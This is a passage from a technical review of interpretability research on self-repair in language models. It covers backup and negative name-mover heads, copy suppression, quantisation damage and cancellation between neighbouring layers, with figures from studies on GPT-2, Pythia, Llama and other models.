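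A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurement with one late head in each of four models, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. In over 40% of cases in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect, which is a lot for one of the layer's 11,008 neurons. But that neuron was chosen separately for each token, after the ablation, so the result is weak evidence of how much a neuron picked in advance would restore.

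Rushing and Nanda estimate that around 60% of the neurons in the layer changed by a negligible amount. The other 40% changed slightly, some in each direction, and much of this change cancelled out. The combined repair by the top few neurons can therefore exceed the whole layer's repair. Llama-7B fits the anti-erasure account less well than the three smaller models do, because only its top-ranked neuron typically opposed the correct token in the normal run.

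The neurons responsible also changed from prompt to prompt, perhaps because different neurons suppress different groups of tokens. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A forecaster therefore can't measure a few opposing neurons once and reuse the result for every prompt.

### Evidence from newer models

Work from 2026 extends these findings to newer models but doesn't directly replicate either study, because it uses different components, tasks or measures. Ahmad and colleagues examined instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In all four, they found neurons that oppose an earlier neuron in the normal run, but less so as the earlier neuron's signal weakens. This confirms that newer models have the kind of release that Rushing and Nanda described. Ahmad and colleagues don't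 report what share of a typical head's direct effect these models restore on ordinary text.

Gong and colleagues tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They started with an incomplete set of the heads responsible and added those whose importance grew most when the set was removed. This accounted for the behaviour better than adding the same number of random heads in all eight models, but better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. Heads therefore gain importance after a removal in models other than GPT-2 too, though the method has a smaller advantage over simpler choices in those models.

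The effect of removing several layers together can differ from the sum of their separate effects for reasons other than self-repair. *Accordion* (2026) studies a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the model's prediction loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is a unit of information), but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07 thousandths. Backups would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because removing a component together with its backup raises the loss by more than the sum of the two separate removals. A smaller joint loss could arise if the layers depend on each other, so that removing any one also makes the others less effective. *Accordion* cautions that the mismatch doesn't identify a compensation mechanism.

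### Why models compensate at all

McGrath and colleagues remark that compensation for a missing layer looks like a waste of parameters, because no layer goes missing in normal use. Researchers have proposed four explanations for it, and more than one may be right.

The researchers who first reported backup heads, in GPT-2 Small, thought dropout might be responsible. Dropout sets random parts of a network's activity to zero at each training step, so the network learns not to rely on any one part. But Chinchilla was trained without any dropout and still showed the hydra effect. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout could still increase it in models trained that way.

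*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name-supplying head grew roughly linearly during fine-tuning on the Mary-and-John task, then changed abruptly. It suggests that dropout may have helped create more backup heads, but testing this would require an otherwise identical run without dropout.

Dropout might even work against some forms of compensation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five model families but not in GPT-2 or Phi. They tentatively attribute the exception to those two families' use of dropout. If a layer's output may vanish at random during training, cancelling part of it in the next layer is risky. However, two families are too few to separate the effect of dropout from that of their other differences from the rest.

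McGrath and colleagues propose "natural dropout" as a replacement for the dropout theory. Training might occasionally break a component by accident, and a model that could compensate would then perform better. This would explain why self-repair appears without deliberate dropout. They present the idea as conjecture, and supporting it would require evidence that components do break during training and that backups develop in response. Natural dropout would favor compensation for lost components, but not for components that become too strong. If this were the whole explanation, scaling a component up would trigger little compensation.

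The iterative inference hypothesis holds that each layer updates a draft prediction in the residual stream to reduce its remaining error. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how models normally work. Suppose several heads can copy a name to the output. The earliest one copies it and leaves a signal that keeps later heads from copying it again. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name instead. An overshoot is also an error, so the hypothesis suggests that later layers would damp the effect of an amplified component too.

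Rushing and Nanda give several pieces of evidence for it. Backup heads copy names on some ordinary text even when nothing has been removed. They also began copying the name when the researchers fed them the residual stream that the main heads normally read. This transplant is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it amounts to zeroing every layer between the two groups of heads. Finally, some heads contribute less when they receive a copy of their own output.

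Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers left models with 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and that models with more layers were more robust. One would expect this if neighbouring layers make similar changes to the residual stream. They also propose that models go through four distinct stages from the first layer to the last, which would limit how far apart two interchangeable layers can be.

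Some later work, such as *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), cites self-repair as evidence for the hypothesis that layers refine a prediction step by step. But the hypothesis was introduced to explain self-repair, so self-repair adds little support for it, and the transplants and layer swaps are stronger evidence.

Rushing and Nanda note that models seem not to repair induction heads or the heads that look back at the previous token, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Other tasks need several heads to act in a fixed order, which later layers can't easily repeat. However, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing a model's five strongest induction heads destroyed up to 63.7% of its gain from repeated text, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. The paper interprets the small losses as compensation. The larger models could also have many induction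 heads active all the time, so that losing five would matter little even if the others didn't change.

The remaining explanation is that much self-repair is an accident of the experiment. An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no text would produce, and training is no guide to what happens there. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. They became more cautious after finding that normalisation, which only rescales its input, could cause it.

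Baroni and colleagues add indirect support for the view that the part of self-repair that comes from normalisation is a side effect. They replaced every normalisation step in the GPT-2 models with a fixed scaling and fine-tuned the models to adapt. This raised GPT-2 XL's prediction loss by only about 0.03, so a model that can't repair itself through normalisation evidently predicts text almost as well.

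The accident theory explains compensation by later heads less well. If any large disturbance could trigger this compensation, other ablations of the same size should activate the same backup heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-supplying heads in depth, damage to the task and effect on the output. They then ranked the remaining heads by how much more important each became after the name-supplying heads or a matched set was removed. The ranking identified the known backups with a score of about 0.94 after removal of the name-supplying heads and 0.40 after removal of the matched sets, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed rather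 than on the size of the disturbance.

These controls rule out size as the trigger, but a disturbance of the right size and content may still be unnatural. Ahmad and colleagues come closer to natural conditions in one part of their experiment, where a neuron's activation stays between its values for a true statement and for that statement's false counterpart. Later neurons still adjust, so the response doesn't require extreme activations. The combination of activations is still artificial, because the rest of the model is processing one statement while that neuron's value comes partly or wholly from the other.

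## Removing and quantising the heads of a known circuit

On ordinary text, the components that compensate for a removed one vary from token to token, which makes them hard to track. The Mary-and-John task is easier to study because researchers have worked out what most of the heads behind it do, so they can remove specific heads and see how other known heads change.

### The heads that supply the name

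In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes these sentences. They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average, and was higher in 99.3% of them.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. The explanation involves 26 of them, which form a circuit, meaning a set of components that together produce a behaviour. It has three main steps:

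1. At the second "John", some heads detect that this name has appeared before.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads pick up that signal and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three later heads, the name movers, therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are opposing components, which also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

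The researchers removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had found every head that copies the name. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts that used three unrelated names. This deleted the information about which name to copy but kept the information that a name should come next. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest effect on the output after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like the regular name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". The group includes heads 9.0 and 9.7, whose output can't have changed in response to the removal because no name mover is in an earlier layer. They qualified because heads were selected by the size of their effect after the removal, not by how much it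 had grown.

The negative name movers responded too. Both pushed less strongly against the right name, and 10.7 even began to favour it.

### Which heads make up the loss

In 2026, Gong and colleagues measured the same circuit while testing a method for finding backups. They used zero ablation and a single template, on which the average logit difference was 2.57. The table shows the direct contributions to that difference, in logits.

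| Heads | Normal run | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The direct effect predicts a loss of 2.52 logits, which would wipe out almost the whole difference. The real loss was 0.28, so the rest of the model restored 89% of what the name movers had contributed. The eight backups supplied only about half of this. The other half came from heads outside the group, which include the negative name movers. Together these heads worked against the right name in the normal run and for it after the removal. (Each column uses its own run's final normalisation, so the changes include any effect of rescaling.)

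Removing heads in different combinations shows how much the two groups depend on each other:

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group does little damage while the other is present. Removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, whereas the effects of a random set of the same size were roughly additive. A forecast for removing all eleven heads would therefore be far too low if based on their individual total effects, and far too high if based on their direct effects, which add up to 3.09 logits. About half of the logit difference remained after all eleven were removed.

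The factor of 1.9 doesn't prove that the backups change their behaviour, because two groups that both work all the time could produce a similar figure if a signal from either one were enough for a later component. Gong and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the name movers while holding the backups at their output from the normal run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups accounts for part of the repair.

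That 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11-logit increase in the backups' direct contribution, probably because the remaining heads adjusted again. If the backups can't promote "Mary" more strongly, the negative name movers have less to suppress, so they suppress it even less, which makes up some of the difference.

### How copy suppression leads to repair

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what the negative name mover 10.7 does on ordinary text. They illustrate it with the phrase "All's fair in love and war":

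1. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, "love".
2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this account. When the researchers made the head attend to a single token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. When they gave it the signal for a predicted token, it attended most strongly to that token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. When they removed everything from the head except this mechanism, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. The head therefore normally suppresses predicted tokens, and the repair that follows from this does not require a separate function for responding to damage.

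On the name task, the name movers supply the prediction that the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, suppress. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the signal from the name movers with one from a prompt about other people. The negative heads had attended much more to "Mary" than to "John", but now attended to both about equally. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress "Mary" less, and its logit recovers some of what it lost.

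They measured this release by recording the direct effect of every later head before and after removing the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change, which is a share of the repair, not of the name movers' lost contribution. This figure fits the later finding that heads outside the backup group supply about half of the repair.

When the name movers promote "Mary", the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both shifts, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more. Both changes raise the logit for "Mary".

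This also suggests what might happen if a name mover became stronger than normal. McDougall and colleagues multiplied the output of name mover 9.9 by different amounts and added it to the signal that directs the negative heads' attention. The larger the multiple, the higher these heads' attention scores for "Mary". Their opposition should therefore grow with the name mover, at least for a while. A head's attention weights can't add up to more than 1, so the opposition can't grow indefinitely through attention alone. The experiment altered only this signal and measured attention, so it doesn't show how much of a gain in the final logit the negative heads would cancel.

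Opposing components can also have backups. If a researcher removes head 10.7, the model's prediction of the repeated word stays stronger, and head 11.10 suppresses it more than usual. McDougall and colleagues found that this link explains up to half of 10.7's effect on prediction loss through later components. Weakening an opposing head can therefore raise a logit by less than expected from its direct effect, just as weakening a helpful head can lower it by less.

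The researchers split the name movers' output into the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" and everything else. Removing the "Mary" direction hardly changed how most backup heads responded, and even the negative heads responded partly to the rest of the output. Tracking how strongly the residual stream favours "Mary" would therefore predict some of the negative heads' response but little of the backup heads' response.

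### An exact account of the loss

Gupta and colleagues devised a way to divide the repair among its sources. They use the logit difference as the score and compute every direct contribution with the final normalisation of the normal run. Five quantities then describe what happens when some heads lose part or all of their output:

- D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose.
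- H, the harm, is the fall in the score.
- R, the release, is the amount by which the copy-suppression heads push less against the right name.
- B, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- N, the normalisation term, is the change in the score that these contributions leave unexplained because they use a fixed scale.

They fit together as

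H = D − R − B − N

For instance, if the damaged heads lose 1 logit, release restores 0.3, the backup response restores 0.4 and normalisation restores 0.1, then the harm is 0.2. The equation is always true because N includes whatever the other terms miss. It can break down a result after an experiment, but can't forecast one by itself. D is the loss predicted by the simplest forecast, and D − H is the self-repair.

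B includes every component outside the two special groups, whether or not it is considered a backup. A value near zero could mean that nothing responded or that strong increases and decreases cancelled out.

Gupta and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They call the heads that retrieve the right name retrieval heads. They ranked these heads by direct contribution and removed the top ten. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. The backup response supplied 0.51 of this and release 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

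With ten heads removed, release was close to its limit. The copy-suppression heads lowered the score by 0.41 logits in the normal run, and more than three quarters of that effect was now gone. When the researchers removed twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least twice as large as release. The normalisation term never exceeded 0.21 logits, and beyond about 140 removed heads it made the loss slightly worse.

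A further experiment on the Pythia models tested what triggers each response. Instead of deleting the retrieval heads' output, the researchers hid it from selected later heads and left it available to the rest of the model. The copy-suppression heads suppressed the name less, as expected if they respond directly to the retrieved name. The backup heads barely changed or contributed slightly less, although full removal had made them contribute more. They seem to respond to changes in the wider computation rather than to the missing output. This makes backup harder to predict from the connection between two heads than the release of suppression is.

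### Quantisation as partial damage

Quantising a head to 4 bits rounds each of its weights to one of 16 values. The head still attends to earlier words and adds to the residual stream, but its output is usually less accurate than before. Quantisation therefore tests whether the model compensates when a head is damaged but still active.

Gupta and colleagues quantised the attention weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M and kept everything else at full precision. The rest of the model restored 68% of the 1.70 logits that the heads lost, leaving a net loss of 0.54 logits. Compensation therefore doesn't require removing a component.

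Their rounding was deliberately crude. It spread the 16 permitted values over a range that extended much too far on one side, which left large gaps between values where most of the weights lay. A practical quantiser does far less damage. With better-chosen values, quantising even 170 heads in Pythia-2.8B did not produce a deficit of 0.5 logits.

Rounding can change where a head attends and the direction of its output as well as the output's size, whereas scaling the head by 0.5 changes only the size. The result therefore shows that repair occurs under partial damage, but it doesn't measure the response at any particular scale factor.

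### Repair in small and large models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, that were trained on the same data in the same order. The top ten heads contribute different amounts in different models, so removing ten from each would not do equal damage. The researchers therefore estimated the harm at the point where each model had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. At that point, Pythia-410M had a net gain of about 0.05 logits and Pythia-12B had a net loss of about 0.38.

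They chose the heads on one set of prompts, then repeated the comparison on 2,000 new prompts at a deficit of about 0.8 logits. Where removing whole heads would not have produced this deficit, they scaled down the last head instead of removing it. The table gives the results in logits and lists the backup responses of later heads and MLP layers separately.

| Model | Deficit | Release | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Harm |
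|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Harm doesn't rise steadily with model size. The three smallest models all did slightly better after the damage, while in the three largest between 54% and 68% of the deficit remained as harm. The source of the repair also varies. It was mostly release in Pythia-410M, but almost entirely other heads in the 1B and 1.4B models. A correction measured on one model could therefore fail on another of similar size, even if the total repair matched.

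The copy-suppression heads normally lower the score by about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M, compared with 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so the smaller model's score can rise much more if this suppression weakens. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of small models favour the right name too strongly and that later suppression corrects this. When they measured the score after each layer, it peaked early and then fell in the four smaller models, but kept rising to the end in the two largest.

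This explanation remains uncertain. Overshoot and suppression tended to develop together during training, but the researchers did not intervene to test the link. The overshoot also disappears if the score compares the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name. The 1B and 1.4B models also overshoot, but release barely helped them at a deficit of 0.8 logits.

Harm also accounted for more of the deficit in the bigger models under quantisation, this time with well-chosen rounding. Its share rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though not steadily. In OPT, an older family of open models, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

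The table compares the harm from removing heads with the harm from quantising them, each as a percentage of the deficit. A negative figure means the score improved.

| Damage | Approximate deficit | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing heads | 0.5 | −10% | 76% |
| Removing heads, new prompts | 0.8 | −8% | 68% |
| Quantising heads | 0.5 | 55% | 91% |

Both models repaired less of the deficit after quantisation than after removal. Pythia-410M restored all of it after removal but less than half after quantisation. The size of the deficit therefore doesn't determine how much the model will repair. The experiments don't show that partial damage always gets less repair, because they affect different numbers of heads, and rounding leaves errors in the residual stream where removal leaves nothing. But they do show that a repair rate measured by removal may be much too high for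 heads that remain active.

### Preventing the response

The small net response in large models could mean that later heads hardly react. To test this, Gupta and colleagues took the heads that had responded most, fixed their outputs at their normal values, and let the rest of the model run. They did this first for the backup heads alone, then for the backup and copy-suppression heads together. The table gives the harm in logits.

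| Model | Deficit | Free to respond | Backups held | Both groups held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

(In the 1.4B model, holding the heads also reduced the deficit to 0.71, because the last damaged head was only scaled down and could still react.)

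Later heads in Pythia-12B do respond. Holding 34 backup heads fixed raised the harm by 0.30 logits, about four times the net contribution of 0.07 from all the other heads. Evidently some heads reduce the harm while others increase it, or the helpful heads also act through later components. The researchers suggest that cancellation between heads might explain the small net response, but they haven't tested this.

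With both groups held fixed, the harm exceeded the deficit in the three largest models, and in Pythia-2.8B it was twice the deficit. Removing the retrieval heads must therefore also disrupt later components that rely on them, and the responding heads normally offset this extra damage. Because repair and disruption partly cancel, a direct effect can be close to the real loss even when much of the model has changed.

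The 1B model shows how one kind of repair can replace another. A single head accounted for at least 90% of the helpful response, and later heads together had restored 1.11 logits. Yet the harm was only 0.10 when that head was held fixed, and it rose to 0.82 when the copy-suppression heads were also prevented from responding. Suppression probably relaxed when the backup head could not respond. Measuring each response separately and adding the results would miss this interaction.

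### Do direct effects forecast better in larger models?

When the circuit's heads are removed, the direct effect predicts a loss of about 0.8 logits for Pythia-410M, whose score actually improved. For Pythia-12B, it predicts a loss of 0.85 logits when the actual loss was 0.58, an overestimate of about 46%. That prediction has the right sign but is too inaccurate for precise work. When the heads are quantised instead, the overestimate for Pythia-12B falls to about 10%.

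Model size can't be the whole explanation. Pythia-6.9B restored only 32% of the deficit on the name task, while the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied, which is almost the same size, restored about 70% after losing a middle layer. The two experiments differ in model family, task, score and the kind of component removed, and any of these could matter as much as size. The evidence for a trend also comes mainly from short, templated sentences about two people, so it gives little basis for predicting how a much larger current model would respond on other tasks.

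The trend also depends on which heads are damaged. Gupta and colleagues removed half of the heads in each Pythia model, apart from the copy-suppression heads. When the removed heads included many of the top retrieval heads, the models repaired some of the loss, but larger models repaired less. When they chose heads at random, the average repair was around zero and showed no steady trend with size. Removing so many heads also removes many that could have helped with the repair.

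All of their quantisation tests also left the copy-suppression heads unquantised. Compressing a whole model would damage those heads along with the ones they oppose. In a small model that relies on release from suppression, this could change the predicted effect considerably, because if compression has already weakened the suppression, there is less to release when the retrieval heads fail.

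## Opposition between layers in the undisturbed model

All the experiments so far involve damaging a model and measuring the response, so it is hard to tell whether later layers are responding to the damage or were already counteracting earlier layers. Copy suppression lowers scores even in an undamaged model, but only a few heads do it, and they affect only words that the model already scores highly. Opposition between whole layers is far more widespread, and it changes the assumptions needed to predict the effects of rescaling.

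### Neighbouring layers partly cancel

Patrawala and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream at the same token, counting each layer's attention and MLP outputs together. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If one layer adds a vector of length 10 and the next adds one of the same length at a cosine similarity of −0.2, the second vector cancels 2 units of the first.

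Over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, the reported cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Outputs of layers further apart were mostly at right angles or slightly aligned. Most of the cancellation came from the MLP layers, whose outputs opposed both the previous layer's MLP output and the attention output before them.

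Two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size of the stream in Llama 3.1 8B, are almost always much closer to right angles than vectors with a cosine of −0.2. Their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so even −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from zero.

That comparison makes −0.1 look more unusual than it is, because real layers don't use all 4,096 dimensions equally. In the layers where cancellation is strongest, 500 to 800 dimensions account for 80% of the variation. Patrawala and colleagues therefore made a stricter comparison by pairing one layer's output at one token with the next layer's output at a different token. These mismatched pairs had an average cosine of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the average.

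Neither comparison identifies the cause. Both treat the two layers as independent, although the second layer's input includes the first layer's output, and something earlier in the model could also drive both layers' outputs.

The opposition is real, but the average of −0.2 overstates it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, ran the original code on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and got an average of −0.123 over the layers where the effect is concentrated and −0.025 over all neighbouring pairs. Only the strongest pair reached −0.21.

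Models acquire this opposition during training. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent pattern 5% of the way through training. By 21%, some middle layers had begun to oppose each other, and the pattern then strengthened and spread.

### Changing the strength of one layer's output

To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1. At each step, they measured the cosine between the earlier layer's original output and the next layer's new output.

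The cosine changed almost linearly with the strength of the earlier output. The next layer opposed that output more when it was strengthened and less when it was weakened. This pattern appeared in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B where the opposition occurs, though the plots cover only five random tokens per layer.

The opposition began to weaken at much higher strengths, with some exceptions. The appendix gives the threshold as a scale factor above 3, while the main text mentions amplification beyond 2×. The researchers suggest that this limit is one reason steering often needs extreme amplification. Some levelling off is unsurprising, since each layer normalises its input.

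They give no number for the slope, which a forecaster needs and can't get from a cosine. A cosine measures only direction, so the next layer's output could double in length, and cancel twice as much, without changing the cosine. Dam and Gopalakrishnan calculate the slope on the same model and text. For pairs of layers with a cosine between −0.3 and −0.1, it is about −0.34, which means that if the earlier output grows by 1 unit, the next layer takes away 0.34. For pairs chosen without regard to their cosine, it is −0.28. These are slopes at normal strength, so they describe small changes best.

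When Patrawala and colleagues removed the earlier output entirely, the cosine often turned positive, especially in early layers. This means the next layer wrote in the direction of the missing output, seemingly to compensate for its loss. They connect this to self-repair but warn that such extreme settings don't occur in normal use.

### The propose-and-reject reading

A single percentage might predict much of the next layer's response if that layer opposes everything it reads. But if it removes only some of the content, the prediction depends on what the rescaled component wrote. Patrawala and colleagues favour the second account.

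Their main evidence comes from the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the layer's response to any small change in its input. They took the symmetric part of this matrix, which determines whether a response points along the change or against it, and split it into directions, each with an eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer cancels the whole change, 0 means it leaves the change alone, and +0.5 means it adds half as much again.

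About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. The researchers picked the fifty directions that held the most of the earlier layer's output, at least 15% of it in total. The eigenvalues for these directions clustered near −1 and +0.5 where the two layers opposed each other, and near 0 where they didn't. The researchers concluded that the correction is selective, because a layer that shrank the earlier layer's output by a fixed share would produce only one cluster.

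They interpret this as "propose and reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer might remove the wrong ones.

Some of their other findings fit this hypothesis. Opposition is more common at numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text. In Llama 3.1 8B, line breaks had an average of 12.4 opposing pairs of layers, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Each extra 1,000 tokens of context added about one opposing pair. But the researchers say they did not test the hypothesis.

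### Attention, co-writing and damping

Dam and Gopalakrishnan approached the question by removing the earlier layer's output from the input of the next MLP layer and leaving everything else unchanged. This splits what the next layer writes along the earlier output into three parts:

- Attention is what the next layer's attention writes in that direction.
- Co-writing is what its MLP writes in that direction when the earlier output is missing from its input.
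- Damping is how much less the MLP writes in that direction when the earlier output is present.

The total is attention + co-writing − damping, and the layers oppose each other when this total is negative. The table's values are fractions of the earlier output's length, averaged over layers from about one eighth to five eighths of the way through each model.

| Model | Attention | Co-writing | Damping | Total |
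|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.007 | 0.148 | 0.276 | −0.135 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 | −0.036 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.148 | −0.048 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.178 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.109 | 0.117 | −0.025 | 0.251 |

The damping matters more than the total for predicting the effect of rescaling, because it is the part that changes with the earlier output. GPT-2 Small's MLP layers damp the previous output about as much as Phi-3-mini's do, but the other two terms outweigh the damping. Its neighbouring layers therefore reinforce each other on average, which makes the model appear to lack the mechanism.

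Phi-3-mini is an exception for a different reason. Its raw cosine is positive (+0.083) because all tokens share a component in each layer's output. After Dam and Gopalakrishnan subtracted each layer's average output and excluded the first token and a few unusually large dimensions, the cosine was −0.052. Phi-3-mini therefore also shows slight opposition, and both GPT-2 and Phi damp the previous layer, which weakens the idea that dropout prevents opposition in these models.

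The split also offers a simpler explanation for the apparent emergency response. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the next MLP writes 0.148 along the earlier output when that output is removed, and 0.276 less when it is present. A straight line through these two points gives a positive value at removal, so a mechanism that detects damage isn't needed to explain it.

If removal triggered a special response, results at intermediate strengths should fall well off that line. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested scale factors of 0.5 and 1.5. In this model, the larger of the two deviations from it was typically 14% of the damping, or about 0.04. The response is therefore nearly linear on both sides of normal strength.

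Training changes damping much more than the other terms. OLMo-1B's damping rose from 0.004 to 0.304 between 2 billion and 3 trillion tokens of training, while its co-writing stayed between 0.120 and 0.175. The cosine turned negative between 33 and 64 billion tokens. Opposition can therefore appear partway through training even if the next layer's own tendency to write in that direction hardly changes.

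### How a closed gate opposes what it reads

Most current language models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. One measures how much of a certain direction is in the residual stream, and the other computes a gate value. The neuron's activation is the product of the two.

A gate is closed when its value before the activation function is zero or below. With ReLU, a closed gate outputs exactly zero. The more common SiLU and GELU functions output slightly negative values for negative inputs, with minimums of −0.278 and −0.170 respectively, so a closed gate still lets through a small negative multiple of the neuron's input.

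Suppose a neuron writes along the same direction it reads, and its weight vectors all have length one. If the gate's input is −1, SiLU gives about −0.27. When the stream contains 2 units of that direction, the neuron adds −0.54. If an earlier component raises this to 3 units, the neuron adds −0.81, which cancels 27% of the increase. If the component lowers it to 1 unit, the neuron adds −0.27, which makes up 27% of the decrease. As long as the gate's input stays fixed, the neuron offsets the same fraction of any change, whether an increase or a decrease.

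Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 53% to 91% of neurons in the middle layers of ten gated models are aligned, meaning they write at least partly along the direction they read. They also found that 62% to 83% of gates are closed at any given token. Aligned neurons with closed gates accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping of the previous layer's output. The figure can exceed 100% because aligned neurons with open gates amplify what they read, offsetting some of the damping.

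This also helps explain why the response isn't perfectly linear. Removing the previous layer's output opened or closed 9% to 13% of the MLP's gates. The neurons whose gates switched carried only 3.4% to 6.0% of the total activation.

Models without gates can produce damping in another way. In Pythia-160M, it comes from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU and has no gates, shows no damping of the previous output.

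### Does the MLP single out the previous layer?

If closed gates damp any input to the MLP, they should damp unrelated vectors about as much as the previous layer's output. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by adding small changes in different directions to the MLP's input. In nine of the ten gated models, the damping along the previous layer's output was within 9% of the damping along a random direction. In Phi-3-mini, it was 20% higher.

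A random direction may be a poor comparison, since the outputs of real layers share some structure. A second comparison therefore used the same layer's output at another token. All ten models damped this substitute slightly more than the layer's output at the original token, although the substitute contained nothing for the next layer to cancel at that position.

This is compatible with the near-zero cosine that Patrawala and colleagues found for mismatched tokens, because an MLP can damp only what is in its input, and another token's output is normally not there. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan put another token's output in the input, the MLP damped it too.

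They also repeated the Jacobian test on the original model and text. The table shows the eigenvalues of the fifty directions that account for the largest share of each vector, and the slope of the whole layer's response along that vector.

| Vector | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above +0.25 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous layer's output | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
| Same layer's output at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
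| Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |

The two clusters appear for the previous layer's output, as in the original study, but a similar pattern appears for another token's output. The pattern therefore isn't good evidence that the next layer has identified unsuitable content.

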